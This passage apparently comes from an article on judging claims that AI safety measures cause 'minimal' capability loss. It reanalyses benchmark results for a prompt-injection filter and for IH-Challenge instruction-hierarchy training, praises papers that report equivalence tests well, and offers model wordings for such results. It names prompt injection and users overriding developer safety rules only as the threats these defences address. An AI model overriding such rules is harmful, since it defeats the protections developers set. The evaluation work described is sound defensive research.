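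On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o's win rate was 54.0% without the filter and 54.1% with it. Llama 3.1 8B's was 25.9% without it and 26.2% with it. The paper states that defences of this kind "preserve utility nearly perfectly" and attributes the differences in the table, which has no confidence intervals, "mostly to random variance".

The 0.1-point difference could well be due to chance, but the test could also have missed a real loss. If each verdict was either a win or a loss and the two scores were independent, the difference for GPT-4o has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Its 90% interval therefore runs from a 4-point fall to a 4-point rise.

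The prompts are a bigger problem. Only 208 of the 805 include any data for the filter to clean, so the other 597 could not reveal any damage. A fall of 4 points across the whole set would mean a fall of about 16 points on the 208. The paper could have reported results for those 208 separately.

The paper also includes a second test that suits the claim better. AgentDojo has a model carry out 97 tasks using tools and measures whether they succeed. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 79 tasks (81.4%) without the filter and 77 (79.4%) with it. The paper reports this drop and describes the filter's average loss in performance across the two tests as about 1%. Even if the filter affected only those two tasks, a rough 90% interval for the loss would extend beyond 4 percentage points.

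The paper also reports that the filter works poorly when the user's message is very long, and that developers must then give the filter a shorter version of the message. Neither average shows this loss of quality. The evidence supports a narrower claim than "nearly perfectly". There was no sign of a large loss on general prompts, and the small drop observed on tool tasks can't be measured precisely with only 97 tasks.

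### IH-Challenge: when is a loss "minimal"?

OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the more trusted party when instructions conflict, so that a user cannot override a developer's safety rules. Their paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), reports large safety gains "with minimal capability regression".

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
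| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust, harmless requests handled correctly | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat win rate against the older model o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The paper reports "slight regressions" in the last two rows, so this is not a null result, and the disagreement can only be about their size. The table and its description give no margin, interval, number of prompts or grader for the chat win rate. With about 660 prompts or more, a 5-point fall would be statistically significant even if the two scores were independent.

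The opponent here is o1, which the original model beat 71% of the time, so the earlier rule that a win rate falls by half the share of ruined answers does not apply. If training ruined a share r of the answers and left the rest unchanged, the new win rate would be 0.71 × (1 − r). A fall to 0.66 would then mean that training ruined about 7% of the answers. The fall could equally come from a slight decline across many answers.

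The prompts for this measure resemble real ChatGPT conversations, so it is probably the closest to what users would notice. It is also one of the two measures that fell most. A fair summary is that scores on the science and mathematics tests held steady and the chat measures fell by 5 and 6 points. Calling this loss "minimal" requires a reason why it is acceptable. The safety gains could be part of that reason, since unsafe behaviour on one set of evaluations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

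Some claims do not depend on a judge's opinion of quality, so a reader doesn't have to ask whether the judge could see a difference. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model to follow a set of principles "without sacrificing endtask performance", and supports this with accuracy on three reasoning tests that have known answers. A reader still needs the confidence intervals and should not extend the claim to essays or advice.

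### Papers that reported it well

Xu and colleagues needed to show that their edits changed only an answer's style before they could call a judge's reaction to the edits a bias. For two kinds of edit, human raters compared 250 pairs each on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from 3. They wrote that this was not evidence of equivalence, and ran two one-sided tests with a margin of 0.30 points set in advance, which all eight averages passed.

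The paper also reports the averages and standard deviations, so a reader can check the result. The lowest average was 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.55, which gives a 90% interval of about 2.88 to 3.00. The margin is open to argument, since an average fall of 0.30 could mean that 15% of answers became two points worse. The paper helps address this by reporting the share of individual ratings in which the edited answer was judged worse, which was at most 6.3%.

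A passing result can still be close to the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a 90% interval of +0.002 to +0.229 rating points, which is inside its margin of 0.25. Readers can calculate from this interval that the 95% interval would end at almost exactly 0.25.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* shows how to report a test that did not settle the question. It tests whether technical choices, such as how many of a model's word probabilities a service returns, change measurements of the model's confidence. Using margins fixed beforehand, it found that the effect of one choice was within the margin and the effects of others clearly exceeded it. It reported three further comparisons, on 198 questions, as inconclusive, including one that found a difference but could not show whether the difference exceeded the margin.

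For each null result, Zhang and Yang report the size of the effect it excludes. When they gave the old and new judges the same facts, the gap between the judges' scores shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.16. They wrote that the test excluded effects of 0.143 or more, rather than that the facts made no difference. They also report the smallest effect each test had 80% power to detect.

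In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), AI judges gave AI-written school mathematics questions slightly higher average scores than official ones, at 4.89 against 4.80 in one comparison. But when An tested 24 criteria separately, the two sets were equivalent on only 9 to 12, with gaps in depth and difficulty. An does not claim that the two sets are comparable.

When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to their test of AI labellers, the pass rate for models better than people fell from 98.4% to 3.0%. They say that failing an equivalence test shows only that the model differs from a human labeller, possibly because it is better.

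### Model wordings

These use the earlier invented comparisons, with a 5-point margin. The control result in the first is also invented.

Loss ruled out beyond the margin:

> On 1,000 everyday prompts, the safety-trained model's win rate against the baseline was 49.0% (90% interval 46.5% to 51.5%), with ties counted as half a win and answer order randomized. On control pairs with a known loss of quality, the judge chose the better answer 90% of the time. Allowing for that error rate, the result rules out a fall of more than about 4.4 points, which is within the 5-point margin set before the test. The result does not cover refusals of sensitive but harmless requests, which have a separate test.

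Inconclusive:

> On 200 everyday prompts, the win rate was 49.0% (90% interval 43.4% to 54.6%). The test neither found a loss nor ruled out a fall of 5 points. A model with no loss would have had only about a 43% chance of passing, so a claim that quality held would need a larger test.

Loss found:

> On 1,000 everyday prompts, the safety-trained model's win rate was 45.0% (95% interval 42.0% to 48.0%). This is 2 to 8 points below the 50% expected if safety training made no difference, so the loss may be smaller or larger than the 5-point margin.
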